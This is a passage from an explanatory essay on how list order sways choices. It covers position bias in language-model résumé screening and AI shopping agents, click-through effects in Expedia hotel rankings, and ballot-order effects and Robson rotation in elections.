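P(*b* wins when first) = (0.4 + 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.875.

Over both orders, *b* now wins (0.375 + 0.875)/2 = 62.5% of the time. The model also preferred *b* at temperature 0, but the bonus hid that preference.

### Hidden preferences in résumés and paint colours

Yin and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, three small models from 2024, far behind those of late 2026. They asked each model to pick the stronger of two résumés for a mechanical engineer, nurse, journalist or estate agent, or the better of two paint colours for a child's room. Colours are a useful check because they have no gender or race. They sorted the options into four tiers of quality and compared options within a tier, choosing pairs in which neither option always won.

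For colours at temperature 0, every model chose the same position at least 98% of the time in every tier. The researchers then asked about each pair 600 times at temperature 1. In eight of the twelve combinations of model and tier, one colour won significantly more often than the other. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, chose black over hot pink 61% of the time, though at temperature 0 its choice had depended almost entirely on which came first. For résumés, five of the twelve pairs showed a significant preference.

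Most of these preferences were weak, with the favoured option winning between 54% and 66% of the choices. The published p-values for colours match one-sided tests, which are easier to pass. Two-sided tests would leave seven significant results instead of eight, though three of the colour results are so strong that the choice of test makes no difference to them.

The results for the other seven résumé pairs do not prove that the model was indifferent. If the bonus in the worked example were 0.6 instead of 0.2, the first option would win every time even with the noise, so *b* would get exactly half the choices at both temperatures. Something similar probably happened with the résumés. In four of the seven cases, the model had chosen one position at least 99% of the time in the main résumé tests at temperature 1, so a preference could have had almost no effect on its choices.

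The study shows that order can reverse a weak preference. It can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers selected pairs that were already close. They also had no outside standard for which résumé in a pair was better, so when they write that order leads a model to choose an inferior option, they mean inferior by the model's own choices at a higher temperature.

### First place for strong options, later places for weak ones

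The models favoured different positions depending on the quality of the options. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each model, run at temperature 1, chose the first résumé.

| Quality of both résumés | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| Good | 23% | 11% | 83% |
| Mediocre | 3% | 1% | 8% |
| Weak | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three models favoured the first of two excellent résumés and the second of two weak ones, but they switched at different quality levels. Their choices between colours followed a broadly similar pattern. With three options, the models again favoured the first when quality was high, and the second or third when it was low. GPT-4o-mini chose the middle résumé between 82% and 92% of the time in the three lower tiers.

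Yin and colleagues suggest that a model compares each option with a standard learned in training, which raises the value it gives a good first option and lowers the value it gives a poor one. They acknowledge that this does not explain the preference for the middle. They also repeated the colour test on Claude 4 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2025. It chose the first colour 91% of the time in the top tier, then 16%, 4% and 2% in the lower tiers, so the shift is not confined to small models.

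If the shift holds generally, a single measurement of position bias can mislead an employer. A tool that favours the first of two strong candidates for a senior job may favour the last of two weak ones for a job that attracts few good applicants. An average over both jobs could then show no bias.

### Order and gender in the same experiment

A larger hiring experiment lets us compare the effect of order with gender bias, which employers already worry about. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. The experiment covered 70 professions, with ten job descriptions for each, and presented every pair twice to each model. This produced 30,800 decisions, of which about 0.4% were unusable.

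Rozado swapped the names on the CVs between the two presentations. Each CV therefore appeared once with a man's name and once with a woman's, so a better CV could not explain a preference for either gender. The design also balanced gender against order, so the two effects could be measured separately.

The models chose the woman in 56.9% of decisions and the candidate listed first in 63.5%. The order effect was about twice the gender effect, measured from an even split. All 22 models favoured women, and all but one favoured the first candidate. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model, favoured the second. If a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, a first-place share of 63.5% would mean that order decided at least 27% of comparisons, twice the 13.5-point gap from an even split.

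Rozado notes that the CVs were closely matched and that language models wrote them. Order would probably matter less in a pool with larger differences in quality. But an employer choosing among finalists usually faces candidates who are about equally good.

The two effects were closer in size in a second experiment, Rozado's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), which had 20 models choose between two people in 24 situations. In the half that offered something good, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place, the models chose the first person in 57.2% of cases and the woman in 56.4%. In the other half, which asked whom to lay off, evict or blame, the order effect was much weaker or absent. Yin and colleagues also found that the preference for the first person depended on how attractive the choice was. But they varied the quality of the candidates, while Rozado varied what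 happened to the chosen person, and the preference weakened in Rozado's study instead of reversing as it had in theirs.

A strong order effect can also hide a gender bias. When Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare men's and women's résumés in the "good" tier, it chose the woman 41% of the time when she was listed first, but chose the man only 6% of the time when he was listed first. In the "weak" tier it always chose the second candidate, so men and women each won half the comparisons, and an auditor who looked only at that tier would have found no gender bias.

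### Newer audits of hiring models

Résumés with a known difference in quality provide a harder test of whether order only breaks ties. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) started with 14 résumés, each meeting every requirement of a different job. They made weaker versions by removing required qualifications, such as database experience for a software engineer, and stronger ones by adding preferred qualifications. When 15 experts in the relevant fields checked the résumés, about 80% of their judgments agreed with the intended ranking.

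All four open models in the study, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra, chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. The increase was 45% for DeepSeek and 58% for Nemotron. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models chose it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker candidate was then more likely to win. That does not quite follow, because the models could also declare a tie. Either way, the stronger candidate won less often because its résumé came first.

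When DeepSeek and Nemotron scored each résumé alone, both gave a lower average score in 11 of the 14 jobs if one required qualification was missing, and in all 14 if three were. Order therefore seems to have outweighed differences that the same models could usually detect, which is stronger evidence against the tie-breaking account than a 54% preference between two shades of paint.

The direction of the effect is harder to reconcile with earlier results. The models Rozado tested mostly favoured the first candidate, while all four of these favoured the second. In lists of four résumés, the strongest was also most likely to be chosen when it came last. The quality-dependent shift could explain this only if the models rated even résumés that met every requirement as fairly weak.

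Other recent models show a much smaller effect. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on hiring, lending and medical triage. Each model ranked four applications at a time and could give several the same rank. When the four differed only in the applicant's name or in an irrelevant detail such as a hobby, the models gave them all the same rank every time. When the applications differed in quality, the models never ranked all four the same, and the applicant listed first gained 0.11 places on average, or roughly one place in every nine rankings.

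This effect was about twice the largest demographic effect in the study, but the uncertainty was too great to say which was larger. It also appeared among applications of different quality, where the models had a basis other than order for choosing, and it persisted when ties were allowed.

Letting a model declare a tie may help even less with real applicants, whose résumés never match word for word. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on pairs of résumés that described the same qualifications in different words, and let them choose either one or neither. The models did not reliably choose neither. Some were good at spotting real differences, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better-qualified candidate in 96% of unequal pairs. Recognising that two differently worded résumés are equally good seems to be a separate skill.

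Castleman and colleagues put the résumés in random order, so position bias could not systematically favour one group in their results. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Before a Human Reads the Name* by having models judge each résumé alone. Both are sound ways to study demographic bias, but an employer who relies on such an audit needs to use the same safeguard. A model that treats men and women equally when the order is random may treat them unequally if the employer's software always lists candidates alphabetically or by date of application.

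### A difference of degree

In the worked example, the preference for *b* is fragile only because the gap of 0.1 is smaller than the bonus of 0.2. With a bonus of 0.05, the same preference would count as robust, even though the gap would be the same. A fragile preference is therefore a kind of near-tie, in which the gap between the options is smaller than the bonus.

Experiments with other kinds of choice fit this pattern. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. They treat temperature as the size of a random disturbance added to each option's value, like the noise in the worked example. Moving an option could change the value a model gave it, but the models still ranked the investments consistently, and the instability was visible only when two options were almost equally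 attractive. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) gave models contradictory instructions in different formats and also found the largest order effect between the two formats that the models followed about equally often.

The same dilemma can also look like a tie or a real preference depending on how the model is run. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 18 dilemmas about values, with the two options labelled A and B. Through Anthropic's subscription tool, the model mostly chose the same letter in both orders, whichever option it labelled, on 61% of the dilemmas. The share was 39% through Anthropic's API and 22% with reasoning switched on. Some choices that had looked like ties therefore became clear preferences.

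Yin and colleagues regard tie-breaking as fairly harmless and the reversal of a preference as a real distortion. How much harm a reversal does depends on the size of the gap between the candidates. Reversing a preference of 54 to 46 does an employer very little harm, while passing over a candidate who has a required qualification for one who lacks it could do a great deal. An employer therefore learns more from the largest difference in quality that order can outweigh than from a count of fragile preferences.

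### What the rejected applicant loses

An applicant who loses because of order usually cannot find out whether the applicants were otherwise tied, because the employer typically runs the comparison once, in one order, and the record contains only the winner.

If the model rated two applicants equally, the rejected one had as good a claim to the job as the winner but a smaller chance of getting it because of the order. If the model had a weak preference for the rejected applicant that the order overturned, the applicant has a stronger complaint and the employer also has a reason to fix the problem, because it hired the person its own tool rated lower.

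Even so, a preference hidden by order may not be based on merit. In Yin and colleagues' tests, Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, even though each name appeared equally often on each résumé. If a candidate named Christopher Taylor had lost the job because of order, removing the order effect might only have restored an advantage that came from his name.

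Being listed second lowers an applicant's chances by the same amount whether order breaks ties or reverses preferences. At the average rate in Rozado's hiring experiment, an applicant with a typical CV would win 63.5% of comparisons when listed first and 36.5% when listed second. An applicant who had to win three separate comparisons would succeed about 26% of the time if always listed first, and about 5% if always listed second.

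Even if every employer lists applicants alphabetically, the same people won't necessarily lose everywhere, because models differ in which list positions they favour. If some employers use models that favour the last candidate, as the models in Roy and colleagues' study did, the disadvantages partly cancel out across employers, though each decision is still just as arbitrary.

Human recruiters have this problem too. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), a study of software that sorts CVs for academic jobs, notes that people usually read applications alphabetically or in order of arrival, so they are most tired when they reach any strong candidates at the bottom of the pile. An employer can easily give a model the same two CVs in the opposite order, whereas a committee cannot forget the CVs it has already read.

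## How much does list order sway recommender users and shopping agents?

A committee usually reads every CV in an alphabetical pile, but someone searching for a hotel online may open only one result. A hotel near the bottom can therefore lose without anyone comparing it with the winner. AI shopping agents can read a whole list at once, yet many still favour certain positions. First position is worth about 1% of a product's price to some agents and more than 80% to others.

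### Why the top of the list gets more clicks

How often users click a result depends on its rank as well as its relevance. These effects are hard to separate because search sites put the most relevant results first. Showing results in random order separates them, since a result's rank is then unrelated to its relevance.

In an experiment in 2012 and 2013, the online travel agent Expedia showed some customers hotels in its usual order and others in a random order. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed 166,036 of these searches, 31% of them in random order. Customers saw 27 hotels on average, and in 93% of searches they opened only one hotel's page.

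In the random lists, a hotel in the first five places was 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than a similar hotel in place 21 or lower. The advantage was 2.7 points for places 6 to 10 and 0.8 points for places 16 to 20. These differences are large given that the average hotel in the random lists had only about a 4.4% chance of a click.

Once a customer had opened a hotel's page, the hotel's position in the list made no detectable difference to whether they booked it. The order therefore affected which hotels people examined, but not how much they liked them. This means a far better hotel can lose because nobody looked at it, whereas the constant bonus in the earlier examples could never make a much worse option win.

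People might favour the top of a list because looking further takes effort, or because they trust the site to put the best hotels first. Ursu separated these explanations using advertisements on Expedia, which often filled places 5, 11, 17 and 23 with discount offers for unnamed hotels. Such an offer pushes the next hotel down a place but leaves its rank among the hotels unchanged, so customers have no reason to think worse of that hotel. They still clicked on the hotel less, which points to effort. In web search, Glick and colleagues found that scarce attention explained part of the effect of rank, but trust in the search engine explained more.

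Ursu estimated that moving up one position in the list was worth $2.64 on average, for hotels that cost about $160 a night. The journal version of *The Power of Rankings*, published in 2018, lowered this to $1.92. Earlier estimates, from data in which the order was not randomized, had reached $35. Expedia released only searches with at least one click and included extra searches that ended in a booking, so the results may not hold for visitors who left without clicking.

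### How a tie turns into a lasting lead

Expedia's usual order came from an algorithm that predicted clicks and bookings from inputs such as each hotel's price, quality, match with the customer, and past clicks and bookings. Because a hotel's position in the list affects its clicks, which then affect its later position, a tie-breaking rule can start a feedback loop. This can happen even though a live system, unlike the faulty recommender tests, has no correct answer to list first.

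Suppose two new hotels, A and B, are equally good and have the same score:

1. The tie-breaking rule puts A first, perhaps because of its name.
2. Every customer looks at the first place and 60% also look at the second. Of those who look at a hotel, 10% click on it.
3. After 1,000 searches, A has 100 clicks and B has 60.
4. The system takes clicks per search as its new score, which is 0.10 for A and 0.06 for B. A now comes first on its score.

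An engineer who checked the scores at this point would find no tie, and changing the tie-breaking rule would make no difference. Nor would a moderate improvement in B. If B became good enough that 15% of those who looked at it clicked, it would get 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 clicks per search from second place, still fewer than A. In general, if a share *e*₁ of customers look at the first place and *e*₂ at the second, and *r* is the share of lookers who click, B overtakes A only when

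*r*(B) / *r*(A) > *e*₁ / *e*₂.

Here B has to be more than 1.67 times as attractive as A, so a rule meant for choosing between equal options can now favor A even when B is clearly better.

Tossing a coin for every search would prevent this, because each hotel would come first half the time and get about 80 clicks per 1,000 searches. Tossing it only once, when the hotels first appear, would give the winner the same lead. The engineer could also correct the clicks by dividing them by the share of customers who looked at each hotel, which gives B 60/0.6 = 100, the same as A. That requires a good estimate of the 60%, which an experiment with random order can provide.

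The example scores hotels on clicks alone, which exaggerates the loop. Expedia's other inputs would give B more chances to recover. Ursu also did not measure how often a tie starts such a lead.

AI agents may contribute less than people do to the feedback loop in which items near the top of a list get chosen more and so stay there. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared people and language models choosing from 48 songs. When the order was random, people favoured particular positions in the list more than most of the models did. When popular songs came first, choices became more concentrated. The paper suggests that list position caused some of this increase, and a much larger part of it among people than among the models. That conclusion assumes the models' position bias stayed the same once they could see how many others had recommended each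 song, and testing this would take a further experiment.

### Eight products in random places

The evidence on shopping agents is less reassuring. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a simulated online shop called ACES. An agent sees a screenshot of eight products of one type, such as staplers or fitness watches, in two rows of four, and buys one. For each of eight product types, they created 500 versions of the page, randomly arranging the products and randomly changing their prices, ratings, review counts and labels.

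They then estimated how much each feature contributed to an agent's choices. Their model gives every product a total value and turns these values into probabilities with softmax, as a language model does with its logits. Some of the value comes from the product and some from its row and column. If all eight products were identical, each would win 12.5% of the time without any position bias. The estimates imply these chances instead:

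| Agent | Best place | Chance there | Worst place | Chance there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

All three agents favoured the top row, but their column preferences differed. A seller who paid for the top left corner would do very well with GPT-4.1 but slightly worse than average with Claude Sonnet 4.

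The preference can also change without warning when a model is updated. During the study by Allouah and colleagues, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview had slightly favoured the bottom row, but the official release clearly favoured the top.

The agents still favoured certain positions when the researchers gave them a plain text list of the same products, so reading a screenshot is not the cause. With the text list, Claude Sonnet 4 was about seven times as likely to choose a product in first place as the same product in eighth. GPT-4.1 also favoured first place, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured third.

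### Telling an agent to ignore position

Allouah and colleagues added the instruction "Do not be influenced by the position of the product" to the prompt. In another version, they also told the agent that the user was price-sensitive.

The effect of these instructions is easiest to see in money. Suppose that moving to the top row adds *r* to a product's value, and that multiplying its price by λ takes away *b* × ln λ, where *b* measures how much the agent cares about price. The two cancel when

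λ = exp(*r*/*b*).

For Claude Sonnet 4 with the original prompt, *r* was 1.250 and *b* was 1.740, so λ is 2.05. A product in the top row could cost 105% more and still have the same chance as before. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| Agent | Original prompt | Told to ignore position | Also told that the user is price-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 105% | 80% | 11% |
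| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 75% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 23% | −3% |

Telling the models to ignore position left most of the effect in place. Similar instructions had also done little to reduce position bias in AI judges. Allouah and colleagues report no significant change for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, though the published standard errors suggest that Claude's preference for the top row weakened somewhat.

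Giving the agent a clear preference helped far more. For Claude Sonnet 4, the effect of being in the top row fell by about half, while the weight on price more than tripled. Order has less influence when an agent has a definite reason to choose one product. But some column preferences remained, and Claude Sonnet 4 still clearly favoured the first product in the text list.

The largest figures in the table are rough because the random price changes were typically about 30%, and a premium of 105% is larger than most of the changes the agents encountered.

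### The price of first place

A later study, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026), ran 113,472 trials in which seven language models chose between two similar pairs of headphones or two similar coffee machines. It mainly tested short sales messages, such as "Recommended by audio experts," but also measured the effect of list order. In a set of 14,976 trials, GPT-4o chose the first option 56.3% of the time. This rose to about 65% when the message had little effect and the products were otherwise alike.

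Buecheler and colleagues measured the price increase needed to cancel the advantage of being listed first. They removed the messages, showed each model two identical products, and raised the price of the first until the model chose it only half the time. The last two columns below come from the same test and are averaged over both orders.

| Model | Price value of first place | Chose the dearer product when it cost 2% more | Chose it when it cost 10% more |
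|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.2% | 8% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku | 1.9% | 24% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.2% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% | 47% | 35% |
| Nova Micro | at least 80% | 38% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | at least 80% | 50% | 50% |

The first figure in each row is the width of a near-tie in money. With equal prices, every model almost always took the first product. On headphones costing $130, a saving of about $1.30 was enough to change GPT-4o's mind, while GPT-4o mini needed about $18. (The smallest price difference in the test was 2%, so the values near 1% are interpolations.)

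The wider the near-tie range, the more often order decides. If the price gaps between equally good products were spread evenly from −20% to 20%, order would decide 5% of GPT-4o's choices and 70% of GPT-4o mini's, by the earlier formula *d*/*D*. A shop that always listed its own brand first could charge GPT-4o mini's users 14% more for an identical product and still make half the sales. For Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, first place outweighed every price difference in the test, so the effect of order was not limited to near-ties.

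A premium of 1% seems hard to reconcile with ACES, where a place in the top row was worth a premium of about 100% to GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the models differed, but the difference in tasks probably matters more. Buecheler and colleagues' products differed only in price, so the cheaper one was the better buy. In ACES, the agent had to weigh eight products that differed in several ways, with no guidance on what the user wanted. GPT-4o nearly always chose the cheaper of two products when the saving was 2%, but when one of several otherwise identical ACES listings was 1% cheaper, it chose another more than 25% of the time. The size of the difference that an agent treats as a near-tie therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

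Position can also change how much a product's other features count. For GPT-4o, the message "Only a few left in stock" was worth 6.1% of the price when the product came first and 0.9% when it came second. When Buecheler and colleagues showed the products as an image, position determined the choice almost every time.

Agents face similar choices outside shops. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) cites a study by Blankenstein and colleagues in which agents chose between software tools that did the same job. The agents' choices depended partly on where a tool appeared in the prompt.

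### When 50% looks like indifference

Researchers usually control for order by showing each product first in half the trials and averaging the results. Buecheler and colleagues warn that an agent that always takes the first option then chooses each product 50% of the time, just as an agent with no preference would. The tests of fragile preferences in hiring had the same problem at a temperature of zero.

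A price change can help distinguish agents that use list order to break ties from agents that ignore price. With equal prices, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B both nearly always took whichever of two identical products came first, so on average they chose each product half the time. When one product cost 2% more, GPT-4o almost stopped choosing it, which shows that it had been using order to break a tie. Llama's average stayed at 50% because it was ignoring the price.

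Across the study, Llama-3.1-8B took the first option in about 97% of trials. An auditor who looked only at averages might have concluded that it resisted sales messages, since most of them left its choices at about 50%. Buecheler and colleagues therefore excluded it from their comparisons between models.

The same pattern appeared in Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. When two identical products had the same price, Jev chose the first one listed in every trial. The pattern is therefore not limited to models that answer in text.

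### Taking the first offer

Some agents stop before they have a complete list to compare. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated a market in which AI agents acted for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searched for restaurants or building contractors, messaged the businesses' agents, received offers and paid for one.

The order of the search results had little effect on the leading models. When the researchers listed three identical businesses in different orders, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. But a small model, Qwen3-4B, chose the restaurant listed third 57.1% of the time and the contractor listed third 66.7% of the time.

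The order in which offers arrived mattered much more. The first offer won between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and the third rarely won. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time. The most balanced result came from GPT-4.1 with contractors, where the first offer won 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

Bansal and colleagues think the agents were satisficing, which means taking the first acceptable option instead of looking for the best. This differs from tie-breaking, which happens only after an agent has compared the options and found no reason to prefer one, so it can't make the agent reject a clearly better option. An agent that accepts the first offer makes no comparison, so it passes over any later offer, however good.

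The loss can therefore be much larger. Suppose three acceptable offers are each worth something between $0 and $100 to the customer, with every value equally likely. The best of the three is worth $75 on average, while the first is worth $50, the same as a random pick. Always taking the first gives up the full $25 that comparing the offers would gain. In the earlier example of a small bonus, the chooser lost only 1% of the gain from comparing.

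The experiment does not show how much better a later offer would have to be to win, so the harm to customers is uncertain. Another result from Bansal and colleagues suggests it could be substantial. When they increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that more results led to more early offers from unsuitable businesses, which the agents then accepted. Confusion from the longer list could also explain some of the fall.

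Stopping early can be sensible for a person, who spends time and effort on every extra hotel page, but an agent has less reason to stop because it can easily send another message. The fastest business benefits each time, so the advantage does not even out as it would if the order were random. Businesses would have more to gain from replying quickly than from lowering their prices.

A marketplace could remove the reward for speed by collecting all offers and delivering them together at a set time. The customer's agent would then read them as a list, and the marketplace would have to choose its order.

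## What do ballots show about order effects among people?

A ballot, like a marketplace that delivers all its offers together, has to list someone first. Ballots are the best evidence of how order affects people's choices, because some places draw the order by lot or change it from one district to the next. The candidates listed first then have no other advantage on average, so any extra votes must come from their position. Being listed first adds almost nothing to the vote share of a major party's candidate for a prominent office, but it adds several percentage points for a candidate few voters have heard of.

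### Elections as natural experiments

California draws a new alphabet for each election. An official puts the 26 letters in identical capsules, shakes them in a container and takes them out one at a time. That order replaces the usual alphabet on the ballot. If Campbell and Carlson are running for the same office, their order depends on whether M or R came out first.

*On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects* (Meredith and Salant, 2012) used this lottery to study 7,846 races for city councils, school boards and community college boards. Many of these races fill several seats, so candidates listed first would have won 50.3% of the time if order had no effect. They actually won 55.1% of the time, which means that being listed first won them about one in ten of the races they would otherwise have lost.

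In the 1,717 races with two candidates and one seat, the first-listed candidate won 53.1% of the time. Under the earlier formula, where *s* is the share of comparisons decided by order, this means order decided about 6% of these races. Winners who had been listed first were also more likely to lose the next election, which suggests that some were weaker candidates helped by their position on the ballot.

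In its 1998 Democratic primary, New York City rotated the names from precinct to precinct, so that each candidate came first in about the same number of places. If order had no effect, each ballot position in a race with four candidates should receive 25% of the vote, however popular the candidates are. In the race for governor, the top position received 27.3%. *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes* (Koppell and Steen, 2004) found that in 71 of the 79 contests, candidates did best when listed first.

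In seven of those contests, the advantage of being listed first was larger than the winner's margin. A fixed order could have changed those results, but only if it had listed the right losing candidate first. Meredith and Salant mention 40 Australian races with margins this small, and the winner was listed first in only five of them.

### Order matters most when voters know least

California also rotates candidate order in statewide races from one to the next of its 80 assembly districts. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, analysed 80 of these races between 1978 and 2002. In general elections, they found no detectable effect on Democrats or Republicans. Minor-party candidates typically gained 0.2 to 0.6 points from being listed first, which is a lot for candidates who expect less than 1% of the vote. In primaries, being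 listed first helped candidates of every party.

In *Are ballot order effects heterogeneous?*, King and Leigh (2009) estimated that being listed first gave candidates an advantage of about one percentage point in Australian federal elections from 1984 to 2004. The advantage was larger in places where voters were younger or less fluent in English.

| Election | Advantage of first place, in points of vote share | Study |
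|---|---|---|
| California general elections, Democrats and Republicans | about 0 | Ho and Imai |
| Australian federal elections | about 1 | King and Leigh |
| New York City primary, statewide offices | 1.6 to 2.3 | Koppell and Steen |
| California primaries, Democrats and Republicans | 1.9 to 2.2 | Ho and Imai |
| New York City primary, local offices | 3.6 (median) | Koppell and Steen |
| California primaries, nonpartisan office | 3.4 | Ho and Imai |

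The studies use slightly different baselines, so differences of a few tenths of a point between their estimates mean little. The economist Darren Grant found a larger effect in Texas, where moving from last to first on the ballot raised a candidate's vote share by nearly ten points in races for judgeships and other less prominent offices.

These results make sense if order matters most to voters who have little other basis for choosing. In a general election, the party label gives even an uninformed voter a reason to prefer one candidate. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so they are nearly tied for a voter who has never heard of any of them. The bonus model predicts the same pattern.

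Researchers still disagree somewhat about order effects for major-party candidates. Krosnick, Miller and Tichy reported that George W. Bush did more than nine points better in California in 2000 where he was listed first than where he was listed last. Ho and Imai traced this gap to the way California rotates names. The state draws one order per election, then moves the top name to the bottom in each successive district. With seven candidates, Bush came first in every seventh district, and those districts happened to have more registered Republicans. Ballot order could not have caused that difference, because voters had registered before the election. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all other positions, not just last place, the estimate fell to about one point and was no longer statistically significant.

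A guide to ballot design from the Center for Civic Design (2025) still gives the original figure of ten points for Bush as the top of the range, despite the correction. Better evidence of an effect on major parties may come from Wyoming, where Grant studied nearly five decades of elections. According to the MIT Election Lab, he found that laws giving first place on the ballot to the party that won the last major election add two points or more to its candidates' share of the vote. That is well above Ho and Imai's estimate for California, so the size of the effect may depend on the state or the office.

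### Why the first name gains

The usual explanation is satisficing, in which voters may stop at the first acceptable name, much as some shopping agents seem to accept the first offer. Meredith and Salant tested this on races that fill several seats. A voter with three votes still has at least two left at the second name, so if voters satisfice, candidates listed first and second should do equally well. In the 462 races where six candidates competed for three seats, 284 of those listed first won, compared with 218 of those listed second. Chance would have given each position 231. Simple satisficing therefore cannot be the whole explanation, at least if voters knew they had three votes.

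Order can also mislead voters who have a clear party preference and so have no tie to break. *Ballot Design and Electoral Outcomes* (2025) examines North Carolina elections in which the ballot listed the Democrat first for president but listed judges alphabetically, without their parties. A voter who wanted a Democratic judge and assumed that the first one listed was a Democrat could have voted for the other party's candidate by mistake.

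### Who gains most from first place

The bonus model also assumed that being listed first helps every candidate equally. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, tested this on 29,076 local elections in California between 1995 and 2021, using software to estimate candidates' race and gender from their names.

The raw figures from Freeder and colleagues exaggerate the effect of being listed first. Candidates listed first averaged 33% of the vote and the others 22.9%, but most of that gap arises because first-listed candidates come disproportionately from small races, where candidates get larger shares on average. Half the candidates in a two-person race are listed first, compared with one in eight in an eight-person race. After adjusting for the number of candidates, Freeder and colleagues estimate the advantage at 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

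Even so, being listed first made a candidate 4.7 to 5.8 percentage points more likely to win. A small change in vote share can have a larger effect on who wins because many races are close. If vote shares in two-person races were spread evenly between 30% and 70%, for example, an extra 1.4 points would move 3.5% of candidates from losing to winning.

Among candidates who did not already hold the office, first place added 1.9 points to the vote share of non-white candidates and 1.2 points to that of white candidates. The difference between women and men was not statistically significant. The effect on the chance of winning varied more. First place raised that chance by almost nine points for a non-white woman and by just under 2.5 for a white man. The racial difference was concentrated in the more Republican counties and largely disappeared among incumbents.

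Freeder and colleagues suggest that being listed first draws attention to candidates whom voters would otherwise overlook, but they acknowledge that election results alone cannot establish the cause. Whatever the cause, non-white candidates would lose more votes if a fixed order kept them away from the top than white candidates would in the same position. Alphabetical order is likely to keep many Asian American candidates away from the top because so many of their surnames begin with X, Y or Z.

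### Lotteries and rotation

A lottery gives every candidate the same chance of being listed first, but whoever is listed first still has an advantage. Meredith and Salant studied only races that used a fair draw, and the candidates who won the draw still won more seats. The lottery only prevents the same names from benefiting in election after election. Rotation goes further by sharing the top position among the candidates within a single race, although officials then have to print and check several versions of the ballot.

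Tasmania has used a form of rotation since an amendment to its electoral law in 1979. Voters there number the candidates in order of preference, and some simply number them straight down the page, which Australians call a donkey vote. Robson rotation, named after the politician Neil Robson, spreads these votes by printing as many versions of the ballot as there are candidates. Hawkey (2008), in *A discussion paper on Robson rotation in Tasmania*, gives the five versions for a party with five candidates:

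| Place | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D | E |
| 2 | B | D | A | E | C |
| 3 | C | A | E | B | D |
| 4 | D | E | B | C | A |
| 5 | E | C | D | A | B |

Each candidate appears once in every place, so each gets a fifth of the donkey votes at first, but this balance can break during the count. If B has the fewest votes and drops out, every donkey vote on version 2 passes to D, the next candidate listed. D then holds two-fifths of the donkey votes, while A, C and E still hold one-fifth each. In a sample from Tasmania's 2006 election, 8.3% of ballots for the main parties ran straight down the party's column. At that rate, D's extra fifth would be worth about 1.7% of the party's vote, which could decide a close contest for its last seat.

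The problem was more serious in the Australian Capital Territory, where 22.6% of votes in a sample from the 1998 election ran straight down a column. The territory's electoral commission concluded that these votes had helped to elect two members. The territory now prints 60 versions of the ballot for five candidates. Using every possible order would take 120 versions for five candidates and 5,040 for seven.

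Some of these votes may be sincere. Hawkey found that stronger candidates received up to three times as many straight-down votes as weaker ones, although each candidate was listed first equally often. Some voters evidently wanted the candidate at the top and filled in the rest without much thought.

Voters who follow a pattern can affect a result even if every ballot has a random order. Atsusaka (2024), in *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates*, surveyed people in Oakland and Alaska before their 2022 elections and shuffled the candidates for each person. About 91% of the effects of particular positions were not statistically significant. But people ranked the candidates straight down the list far more often than the 4.2% or so expected by chance for each of the 24 ways to fill in a four-candidate ballot.

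The Alaskan respondents also ranked the candidates twice, usually with the names listed in a different order the second time. The share who filled in the same pattern both times was 31% for the House race and 37% for the Senate race, although no more than 3% had seen the same order twice. Some of these matches must be coincidences, so these percentages do not measure how many people followed a pattern. Atsusaka estimated that donkey votes made up about 0.6% to 3% of the ballots that ranked all four candidates in the actual Senate election.

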